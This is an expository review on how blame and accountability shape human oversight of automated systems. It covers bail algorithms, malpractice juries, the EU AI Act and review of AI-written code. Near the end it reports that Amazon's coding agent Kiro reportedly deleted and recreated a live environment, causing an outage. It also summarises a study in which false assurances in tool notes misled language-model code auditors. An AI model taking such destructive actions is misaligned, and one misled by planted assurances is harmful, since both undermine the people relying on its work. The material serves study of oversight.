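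Marcoccia and colleagues also describe a series of experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied whether an AI system gave accurate answers. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and incentives did not eliminate the problem. Because this design includes correct advice, it could also show whether incentives make people reject good answers, but the result Marcoccia and colleagues report is for cases where the AI was wrong.

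All these sums are tiny. It remains uncertain whether larger penalties, or a threat to someone's reputation, would do more.

### Judging results or judging methods

An overseer can be accountable for the outcome of a decision or for the process they used to reach it. Under outcome accountability, the council's clerk has to explain every forged invoice that gets paid. Under process accountability, the clerk has to show that they compared the invoice with the original order, and isn't blamed if they did so and the forgery still got through.

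Experiments from around the time of Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review of accountability research tended to favour process accountability, in which people are judged on how they make decisions, over outcome accountability, in which they are judged on results. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, list some of its benefits. Process accountability made people more attentive, more thorough in searching for information, and less likely to keep investing in a failing decision. One proposed explanation is that people judged on results become too anxious to think flexibly, while people judged on their methods know that they will be "socially safe" if they can defend what they did. Another is that people know where to direct their effort under process accountability, whereas under outcome accountability they know only that they have to be right.

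Patil and colleagues doubt that these findings carry over to real organisations. In most of the experiments, participants under process accountability didn't know which methods their evaluators preferred, so they had to find reasoning that would satisfy almost anybody, which encouraged careful thought. Employees usually know the approved method and may follow it even when it is bad. The experimenters may also have treated the process groups with more respect. Those participants typically expected an interview about their thinking, while some outcome groups only received a bonus for good results.

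Later tests had more mixed results. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe and colleagues, 2011) reports three studies of judgments that combine several cues. Process accountability led to better judgments in relatively simple tasks, but not in complex ones, where the cues have to be read together. Overseers often face complex tasks. For example, a new bank account number may mean nothing on a new supplier's first invoice, but it is alarming on an invoice from a supplier the council has paid for years.

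*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports the longest test, a ten-month experiment with more than a thousand people in a forecasting tournament. They could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and revise their forecasts as news came in. They were randomly assigned to be held accountable for following a set of guidelines on good forecasting, for their accuracy, for both, or, in a control group, for neither.

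Accountable forecasters did better than the control group. Those who answered for accuracy did better than those who answered for process, and the gap grew over time. But those who answered for process shared knowledge that helped other people more. Forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered only for process, and they shared more helpful knowledge than those who answered only for accuracy. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison depends on the quality of the guidelines, since weak guidelines would make process accountability look worse than it is.

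None of these studies of process and outcome accountability counted wrongful overrides, because the participants were not supervising a machine. The forecasting result also depends on two conditions that oversight often lacks. First, every forecast eventually turned out right or wrong, so people could learn from the results. If the council discovers only one in ten of the forged invoices it pays, a clerk who lets 15 through will hear about one or two of them. Second, the forecasters lost accuracy by erring in either direction, whereas an overseer who answers for outcomes usually answers for the errors they let through and seldom for the good outputs they blocked.

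Tetlock and Mellers warn in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* that process accountability can turn into a bureaucratic ritual, in which people focus on looking rigorous. Outcome accountability gives people a reason to improve their scores by choosing easier questions. An overseer whose job is to tick a box marked "checked" may learn to tick it without looking, and one with an accuracy target may prefer cases that the machine seldom gets wrong.

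### When the question comes, and who asks it

As Wilkins summarises Lerner and Tetlock's review, accountability generally helped most when people learned of it before they decided and did not know what their audience thought. The timing matters because people who expect to justify a decision can still look for more evidence, rather than only defend what they have already done when asked unexpectedly afterwards. Tetlock and Mellers list greater defensiveness among the harmful effects researchers have found. An inquiry after an accident comes too late to improve the decision it examines. A supervisor who announces in advance that they will discuss a few ordinary decisions every week gives the overseer a reason to check before deciding.

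The effect of accountability depends on whether people know what their audience thinks. If they don't, the safest preparation is to consider the objections that anyone might raise, but if they do, they can simply agree with the audience. In *Do the Right Thing*, professional staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, even if it was not the most accurate.

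An overseer usually knows what the boss thinks about the machine, because it is written into the oversight doctrine. This makes applying the laboratory results seriously problematic. People accountable to a supervisor who trusts the system may follow it more, since that is easy to defend, while people whose supervisor remembers the last forgery it missed may override it more. Researchers could test this by giving all participants the same aid and the same interview, but telling half that the interviewer relies on the aid and half that the interviewer distrusts it.

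The wording of the request may also change how people respond. Patil and colleagues contrast a demand to "justify/defend your views" with an invitation to help the questioner understand them. Both require an explanation, but the first sounds accusatory and the second curious. They caution that researchers do not yet fully understand the effects of such signals.

### Experiments that count both errors

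Tetlock and Mellers use signal detection theory to explain why a study of accountability should count both misses and false alarms. They imagine three analysts who are equally good at telling whether a country is developing nuclear weapons. One believes the job requires never missing a case, and so raises many false alarms. That analyst looks best to anyone who counts only misses. Similarly, if an experiment counts only over-trust in automation, a group that had learned to reject everything would get a perfect score.

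Counting wrongful overrides is not difficult. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) did so in an experiment on how to present AI advice, rather than on accountability. Participants judged listings with the help of AI evaluations of photographs and specifications. The study recorded the share of trials with wrong advice on which participants followed the AI, and the share of trials with correct advice on which they overrode it.

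*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment to count both commission errors and wrongful overrides and include an incentive. The researchers showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Beside each table was a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted, but that the researchers had prepared themselves. Participants had to say whether each figure was correct. The researchers scored the last seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong and three were right. Accepting a wrong figure was a commission error, and flagging a right one was a wrongful override.

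Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect on either kind of error. It was a weak incentive, worth an average of 7.5 pence to a participant with a one-in-ten chance of winning. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already trying their best and that some of the tables were too hard.

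The results for different kinds of figures support that last explanation:

| The AI's figure | Share of participants who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| Wrong because of a spelling or digit error | 82% |
| Wrong because it came from another year or category in the table | About 77% |
| Wrong under the definitions in the instructions | 31% |
| Right, but only a specialist would recognise this | 21% |

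The last row describes a single table, from the company BlackBerry. Almost four in five participants rejected a correct figure in that table, although they had no reason to fear blame for accepting it. They didn't know enough about emissions accounting to see that the figure was right. Lack of knowledge alone can evidently cause many wrongful overrides, so an experiment on blame would have to account for it.

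Attitudes to AI mattered more than the bonus. About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey on AI a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical of it accepted fewer wrong figures and rejected more right ones, and they were more accurate overall. But four of the seven figures were wrong, which favoured sceptics. If, for example, sceptics caught 10 percentage points more of the wrong figures and rejected 5 points more of the right ones, they would gain 0.4 correct decisions and lose 0.15 on this task. With 5 wrong figures and 95 right ones, they would gain 0.5 and lose 4.75, so their scepticism would make them less accurate.

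In the most informative part of the experiment, the researchers varied how much effort it took to override a figure. Some participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while others also had to type in the correct value. Those who had to type flagged fewer figures. They accepted more wrong ones, as Beck and colleagues emphasise, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but that difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other participant characteristics.

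The model predicts this result when overriding requires more typing or brings more blame. The threshold for overriding rises, so people accept more wrong outputs but override fewer correct ones. Counting only the accepted errors would have made the typing look purely harmful. Whether it was harmful in practice depends on how much worse it is to publish a wrong emissions figure than to recheck a correct one.

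Beck and colleagues did not test the opposite arrangement, in which accepting a figure takes more effort or risks a larger penalty than overriding it. They could have required people to type a reason every time they approved a figure, or fined them for each wrong figure they approved but not for each correct figure they rejected. If the second half of the claim is true, people would then reject more correct figures, particularly in tables they did not understand well enough to check.

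## Judges and doctors: which mistake gets punished

Judges and doctors often see an algorithm's recommendation before they decide, and some mistakes would get them into far more trouble than others. The model predicts that they will try to avoid the mistake with the worst consequences for them. Whether they do so by following the algorithm or overriding it depends on what it recommends.

### Why judges fear release more than detention

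After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before the trial. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, require a payment first (money bail), or order detention. Many courts give the judge a risk score, based on facts such as earlier arrests and missed court dates, to predict whether the defendant will fail to appear or get arrested again. Some courts add a recommendation to release or detain.

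Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, explains why a judge's two possible mistakes attract very different amounts of blame. Everybody can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can see it when a judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble, because that person has no chance to prove it. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who went on to kill, partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

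A judge who fears blame for a mistaken release has a reason to override an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant and to follow a recommendation to detain one.

### Kentucky's recommendations to release

Kentucky has assessed defendants' risk by formula since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. In early 2011, a court officer would phone the judge, describe the case, and sometimes mention the defendant's risk level, and the judge would decide within a few minutes. The risk level came from a checklist worth up to 24 points, with 0 to 5 rated low, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 or more high.

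In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The checklist stayed the same. A judge could decline the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

Albright uses this change to separate two explanations of how recommendations work. If a recommendation only passes on information, the law should have had no effect, because judges could already hear the risk levels. If it also lets judges point to the law when a release goes wrong, they should have become more lenient with low- and moderate-risk defendants and treated high-risk defendants as before.

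The second prediction was right. In about 131,000 cases, the rate of release without money bail rose 15 percentage points, from 31%, among low- and moderate-risk defendants, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants.

The law also made it compulsory to mention the risk level, so some judges may have been reacting to information they had lacked before. Albright estimates that judges already used the levels in about 80% of cases before the law. After allowing for the other 20%, she finds that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off, an increase of 30% to 40% relative to the 16% rate just above it. The rate also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced only a minor charge and had no risk points, though judges could tell without a checklist that these people were low risk.

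Reducing the penalty for following a wrong recommendation raises the threshold for overriding it. Suppose a judge expects a penalty of 9 for releasing someone who offends and 1 for jailing someone harmless. The judge will then jail anyone with more than a 10% chance of offending. If a recommendation to release halves the first penalty, the cut-off rises to about 18%.

Albright did not measure how much blame the judges expected, so the idea that they had cover from blame is an inference from their decisions. They may have taken the law as a statement of what the public wanted, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. Another version of Albright's abstract attributes the effect only to a change in "the cost of certain decisions", which could include effort as well as blame. Some anecdotal evidence supports the blame explanation, as judges in New York City have said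 in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

In Kentucky, recommendations gave judges cover from blame, which countered a bias towards jail. That cover can also protect a judge who follows a bad recommendation. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases in which officials had miscalculated the sentence that the guidelines recommended. Sentences rose or fell with the miscalculations, so judges were making commission errors, meaning that they followed incorrect recommendations.

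The effect was limited, and judges still demanded money or ordered detention in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it. A brief for the American Constitution Society (2018) found that similar reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools. Both findings can be true, because defendants who no longer have to post money may be people who would have paid and gone home anyway.

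### How judges' overrides compare with the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether judges' overrides improve on an algorithm, using 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm recommended detention for the riskiest 16% of defendants and release for the rest. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release. Per 100 cases, they released about nine defendants against the algorithm's recommendation and detained about ten against it. Judges who cared only about avoiding blame for a release would hardly ever have released a defendant the algorithm recommended detaining.

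Nobody can check the harsh overrides one by one, because the defendants were in jail and nobody could see how they would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked how the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have behaved. The judge had jailed some of those 80, so the researchers had to estimate the answer. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. The researchers could therefore use the pattern across strict and lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if everyone below a given score had gone free.

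| | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Judges who did worse than the algorithm | 90% |
| Judges who did worse than releasing people at random | 69% |
| Extra misconduct under the judges, at the same release rates | 2.4 percentage points |
| Misconduct among the defendants whom judges released | 15.9% |
| Misconduct if the city had released everyone | 14.7% |

"Misconduct" here means missing a court date or being arrested again. The last two rows imply that the people in jail were, on average, less risky than the people judges released. But the 14.7% has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the two groups may have been equally risky.

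The result depends heavily on the estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Without the comparison across judges, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether we assume that all of these defendants would have behaved well or all badly. A more cautious version of the method, which extrapolates less, still gives a share of at least 87%.

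We can learn little about fear of blame from these results. Blame mainly affects how strict a judge is (the criterion, in signal detection terms), and comparing at the same release rate removes that effect. The comparison measures how well judges identify the riskiest defendants (sensitivity). A frightened judge who jailed twice as many people as a colleague, but always those with the highest risk scores, would do as well as the algorithm. Most of these judges did worse because they picked the wrong people to jail.

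The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, so a rule against all overrides would have made their decisions worse. The more skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, none of which the algorithm considered. The less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

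### What judges do when blame feels close

Angelova and colleagues also studied how judges responded after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Although a different judge had usually released that defendant, the judges' release rate in unrelated cases fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, and was back to normal by the fourth. The less skilled judges accounted for the fall. They became much more likely to jail defendants with low risk scores, and the people they still released behaved no better.

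In these extra overrides, judges rejected recommendations to release, as the second half of the two-part claim predicts. Fear of being blamed for the next such crime would explain this. A vivid case would also explain it if it made judges overestimate the danger. That would change their estimate of p but not the penalties for mistakes.

An upcoming election makes a scandal more damaging to a judge but gives the judge no new information about defendants. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

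Judges overrode the algorithm more often after a violent arrest and followed it more often before an election, but in both cases they became more likely to choose jail. When people are blamed more for one mistake than for the other, they seem to lean towards whichever action is safer for themselves. This produces wrongful overrides only when the system recommends the other action. To predict its overseers' mistakes, an organisation needs to know what its system usually recommends as well as who takes the blame.

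### When jurors blame a doctor

A patient who sues for malpractice has to show that the doctor's care fell below the accepted standard. In principle this is process accountability, but a jury hears the case only after something has gone wrong.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor as jurors might. Each read one of four scenarios, in which an AI system recommended either standard or nonstandard treatment and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in all four. When the AI had recommended standard treatment, participants held the doctor less liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended nonstandard treatment, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce the liability they assigned to the doctor.

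A doctor who rejects a standard recommendation goes against both the AI and normal practice, so that result alone cannot show which of the two mattered to jurors. In the other two scenarios, the AI recommended an unusual treatment, so the doctor could follow the AI or normal practice, but not both. If jurors had cared only about normal practice, rejecting the unusual treatment should have protected the doctor. It did not, which suggests that jurors also give some weight to whether the doctor agreed with the AI.

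In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025), mock jurors considered the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too.

| The AI's output | Jurors' reaction after harm | Likely effect on a cautious doctor |
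|---|---|---|
| Recommends standard treatment | More blame for rejecting it | Follow the AI |
| Recommends nonstandard treatment | No protection from rejecting it | No clear push |
| Flags an abnormality on a scan | More blame for a miss | Follow the alarm |
| Finds nothing on a scan | Less blame for a miss than after a flag | Accept the all-clear |

None of these results gives doctors an incentive to override the AI, even though the doctor is the one on trial. Jurors blamed the doctor more for ignoring a warning than for making the same mistake as the AI. In the model's terms, the penalty is higher for a wrongful override than for a commission error, so a doctor who wants to avoid being sued should defer more. However, these experiments didn't test cases where following a false alarm causes harm, such as an unnecessary biopsy. If patients seldom sue over that, doctors have even more reason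 to act on every flag.

Reading a short scenario online is also very different from sitting through a trial, where lawyers on both sides would argue over how reliable the AI was. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that in some countries court-appointed experts determine liability instead of jurors.

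Doctors may face more liability for ignoring AI. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026), most legal experts hold the clinician responsible for the final decision when AI only assists. If using a very accurate tool becomes part of the standard of care, a court could find a doctor negligent for disregarding it.

### What doctors expect and what they do

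Doctors may see their position differently from the mock jurors. Psychiatrists interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025) worried about both mistakes. One said that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault". Others feared legal trouble if their own assessment differed from the AI's. According to the model, heavy blame for both mistakes should make people check more. But psychiatrists can check only so much, because talking with a patient for longer can't establish whether that patient will attempt suicide.

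Research on written medical guidelines, which Angelova and colleagues summarise in their 2023 paper, comes closer to recording treatment decisions than interviews and jury experiments do. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, were not justified by measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment. Doctors therefore often overrode official advice wrongly, even though following it might offer them legal protection.

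Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines. Their greater expertise may explain this, or the doctors treating them may be more willing to depart from a guideline when the patient is unlikely to sue. The study doesn't separate fear of blame from other motives, and it examined general guidelines rather than an AI system's comments on a particular patient.

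### Whether advice softens punishment

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, used real money to test whether advice reduces punishment for selfish choices. Decision-makers could either keep 100 points or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity. Some first read advice, from a person or an AI system, that recommended one of the options. Another 633 people then judged the choices and could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish a decision-maker, who lost three points for each one spent.

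| Selfish choice made after | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| Advice to be selfish | 4.34 |
| No advice | 5.41 |
| Advice to be generous | 6.12 |

Following bad advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, and defying good advice raised it by about an eighth. Whether the advice came from a person or an AI made no significant difference. If honest mistakes were punished in the same proportions, advice would raise an overseer's override threshold from 0.5 to about 0.59. This would make overseers substantially more inclined to follow the system, but far less so than the authority doctrine in the earlier example, which set the threshold at 0.9.

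The decision-makers had been selfish on purpose, though, and people may treat an honest mistake differently. The judges also held decision-makers mainly responsible even when they had followed the advice, so an overseer probably won't escape all blame by saying "the AI told me to".

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act gives overseers authority and information, but it does not specify which mistakes an individual overseer must answer for. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, including many used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The company that develops such a system, called the provider, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, including by disregarding, overriding or reversing its output and by stopping it. The provider must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the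 system, called the deployer, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as courts and recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

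*Automation Bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for naming automation bias only in the provider's duties, because deployers control many of the bias's causes. A hospital, for example, decides how many scans a radiologist must read in an hour. The paper proposes reading Article 26 as requiring deployers to raise awareness of the bias too, although that article does not mention it.

Making overseers aware of over-reliance may also achieve little. A provider could treat adding a paragraph to the manual as enough to meet the duty. In Skitka's experiment, even training about over-reliance reduced only commission errors, not omission errors. A warning also doesn't change the penalties an overseer faces, so a judge who fears losing the next election would still have reason to.

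Enforcement would be hard because a single bad approval doesn't prove bias. The paper suggests that experts could look for signs of inattention in records, such as when an overseer approved each output. The bail research illustrates the difficulty, since even with nearly 38,000 cases, most estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to rely on.

The Act does not mention wrongful overrides. Since a breach of Article 14 can bring a large fine, providers have a reason to design systems that encourage overseers to reject too many decisions rather than too few. Wrongful overrides would harm the deployer and anyone who lost a benefit or a job interview because an overseer reversed a correct decision.

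## Human review of AI-written code

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code by opening a pull request, which shows the lines they want to add or remove and explains why. A colleague reviews it by reading the change, asking for corrections, and approving or rejecting it. Somebody then merges the approved change into the program. A sign-off is a named person's statement that they stand behind the change. Coding agents can now write an entire pull request, in which case the reviewer is overseeing an automated system.

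A reviewer makes a commission error by merging an agent's faulty code, and a wrongful override by rejecting or needlessly rewriting sound code. Reviewers can also make omission errors. Many teams run automated checks on a change before a person sees it, and if the checks raise no alarm, the reviewer may never look at the lines that contain the bug.

Commission errors are very common by programmers' own account. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, 99% said they had accepted AI-written code that turned out to contain a subtle bug. Only 25% said they read every line thoroughly before running it. Wrongful overrides are again harder to count, because rejected code never runs in the finished program.

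### Rules about who answers for the code

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, hold the person who submits AI-generated code fully responsible for the contribution. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* page requires that person to review all the AI-generated code and add their own "Signed-off-by" line, which every contribution needs and an AI agent must not add. The line legally certifies the code's origin and licence, so it doesn't prove that anyone looked for bugs.

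The submitter should also add an "Assisted-by" line that names the AI tool. Kernel developers argued about this label on their mailing list on 2 July 2026 (Maiolino, 2026). One developer wanted the label to state how much the AI had done, from translating the description to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Christian Brauner wanted to drop the kernel-wide rule on the label and let each part of the kernel set its own. He doubted that anyone could enforce the extra detail, and thought reviewers could use the label at most to decide how intensely to review. Laurent Pinchart also saw little value in the label, but wanted submitters to tell reviewers about AI use somewhere outside the permanent record.

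Nobody in the exchange argued against human responsibility. Brauner quoted the rule he introduced at systemd, another Linux project, which requires contributors to "fully own" their code and be able to explain it. Contributors who can't show they understand their code may lose the maintainers' trust and eventually the right to contribute. Carlos Maiolino called this very reasonable. Kubernetes, a project for managing large computer systems, requires contributors to disclose AI use but forbids "assisted-by" lines.

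A study by Hora and Robbes found AI policies in only 118 of the 1,000 most popular repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure of AI use.

### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off rule

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, let the company's coding agent Kiro change a working system. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the system for 13 hours.

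Amazon disputed this account in February 2026. It attributed the interruption to "user error", saying that someone had set the access controls wrongly and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* added that, by default, Kiro asks for permission before acting. The two accounts are compatible, since the access controls allowed Kiro to delete the environment, and it did. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems.

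Amazon's retail website also had outages in March. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes four high-severity incidents in a single week, one of which locked shoppers out of checkout and their accounts for six hours. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, devoted part of a regular meeting to them. According to the Financial Times, a document for the meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but somebody deleted the phrase before the meeting.

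According to Rogelberg's *'Proceed with caution'* (2026), the newspaper also reported a new rule requiring senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presented this as fact. Amazon said the report of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools was false, so it is uncertain whether the rule ever existed.

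Reports agree more closely that Amazon tightened its procedures in some way. Roytburg cites internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV reported a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. NDTV's description does not limit the reset to AI-assisted changes, so it is consistent with Amazon's denial.

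Amazon also said that only one of the March incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon described the cause as "unrelated to AI", but following a system's wrong advice is a commission error even when a person makes the change. A sign-off rule that covered only AI-written code would not have applied to that change.

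### Review at a company that doubled its output

The best evidence on what reviewers do under pressure comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at another company, a mid-sized software business. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. They reached the target in the tenth month.

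| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21 | 44 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

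The company had also grown, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. If the shares in the table apply to those totals, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

Reviewers did more work than before, but most of the extra work was quick. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer can read code carefully and still approve it without comment, so these figures don't prove that reviewers stopped checking.

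A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. Those labelled as AI-written got about 9% more human comments, took about 20% longer from first human review to merging, and were no less likely to get a human review. This doesn't show that reviewers were especially trusting of AI, and it suggests that review thinned mainly because there was so much more code to read.

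The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But these measures miss bugs that nobody has noticed yet and code that works but is hard to maintain. Many of the lost reviews may never have caught much, or the problems may appear later.

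### Whether reviewers become less careful with practice

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests, across 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

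A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found that approval still rose with experience after allowing for the date and the size of the change, although only 65% of reviewers showed this pattern. It also tested whether their comments came to use lower-effort language, as would be expected if they had got into the habit of rubber-stamping, and found no evidence of this.

More approvals could mean more commission errors. But reviewers might also have learned which tasks an agent does well, or how to give it better instructions, and so stopped rejecting sound code. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know how many of the approved and rejected changes were faulty.

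Public datasets show trends in different directions. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that over 50% of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the rate for human-written ones, which held steady at about 14%. However, in 40% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had told the agent to write it. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

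### Labels and ownership

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh and colleagues tested whether people review code more carefully when told that AI wrote it. They asked 385 participants to review a set of changes and accept or reject a proposed revision, which was labeled as written by either a person or an AI. Some revisions were correct and others incorrect, so the experiment measured both commission errors (accepting incorrect revisions) and wrongful overrides (rejecting correct ones). The label had no statistically supported effect on participants' decisions, but more complex code led them to accept more incorrect revisions.

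Other experiments have found that labelling code as machine-written changes how people review it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, describe a study by Huang, Leach and colleagues in which 37 students accepted slightly fewer pull requests when the label named a machine as the author. They also describe a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues in which 28 people checked and repaired AI-written code. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), participants who knew that the code was AI-generated searched and verified more, and repaired it better. The label may have helped in one task and not in the other because repairing code already requires close study, whereas accepting a revision can take one click.

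All three experiments varied who appeared to have written the code but not who would be held responsible for it, so they can't show whether that responsibility helps reviewers find more defects.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* reports a survey that covered ownership. Its 239 respondents, all with some experience of code review, answered the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests.

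| Response | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Would block approval if a part that is probably right can't be verified in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would approve it and record the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Would stop reviewing because ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| Want a statement that someone can explain and maintain the change | 16.3% | 33.9% |
| Want a named person to maintain the code | 13.8% | 12.6% |

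Respondents wanted evidence that a person understood an AI-written change, and cared much less about having a name attached to it. Their answers also imply that they would block a change over an unverified part even if that part was probably right. Most changes blocked in such cases would turn out to be sound, but a block that lasts only until someone supplies evidence may do little harm.

These are statements about what people would do, and Rahman and colleagues make clear that they did not observe anyone's reviews. A reviewer has to notice a doubtful part before blocking a change over it, and someone approving dozens of changes in a hurry may not. That could explain how so many people report strict standards while silent approvals doubled at the company He and colleagues studied. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* finds that willingness to review AI-written code depends on clear ownership, but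 it draws on the same 239 respondents, so its agreement with the other paper is not independent confirmation.

### AI reviewers and false assurances

Many companies now use AI to review code as well as write it, and AI reviewers can make mistakes much like those of human overseers. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested eleven configurations of language models as auditors looking for security flaws. They used 916 pairs of functions (short units of a program), each pair containing a vulnerable function and its repaired version. The models read each function with or without notes from an automated analysis tool.

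Some of the notes contained a false assurance that a safety check was present, or a false alarm that one was missing. The models could have found either mistake by reading the code they were given.

False assurances lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and the models disputed them far more often in their answers. The experiment used isolated C and C++ functions, so the effect could differ when a model reviews a whole program.

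Presenting assurances in the prompt as claims for the model to verify did not reliably help. Accuracy under false assurances at first rose by 18 points, but the gain did not appear again on new functions. Liu and Gao got better results by having the model check each note against the code in a separate step, then showing it which notes had failed. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points on 300 new pairs, without lowering accuracy when the notes were true. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance.

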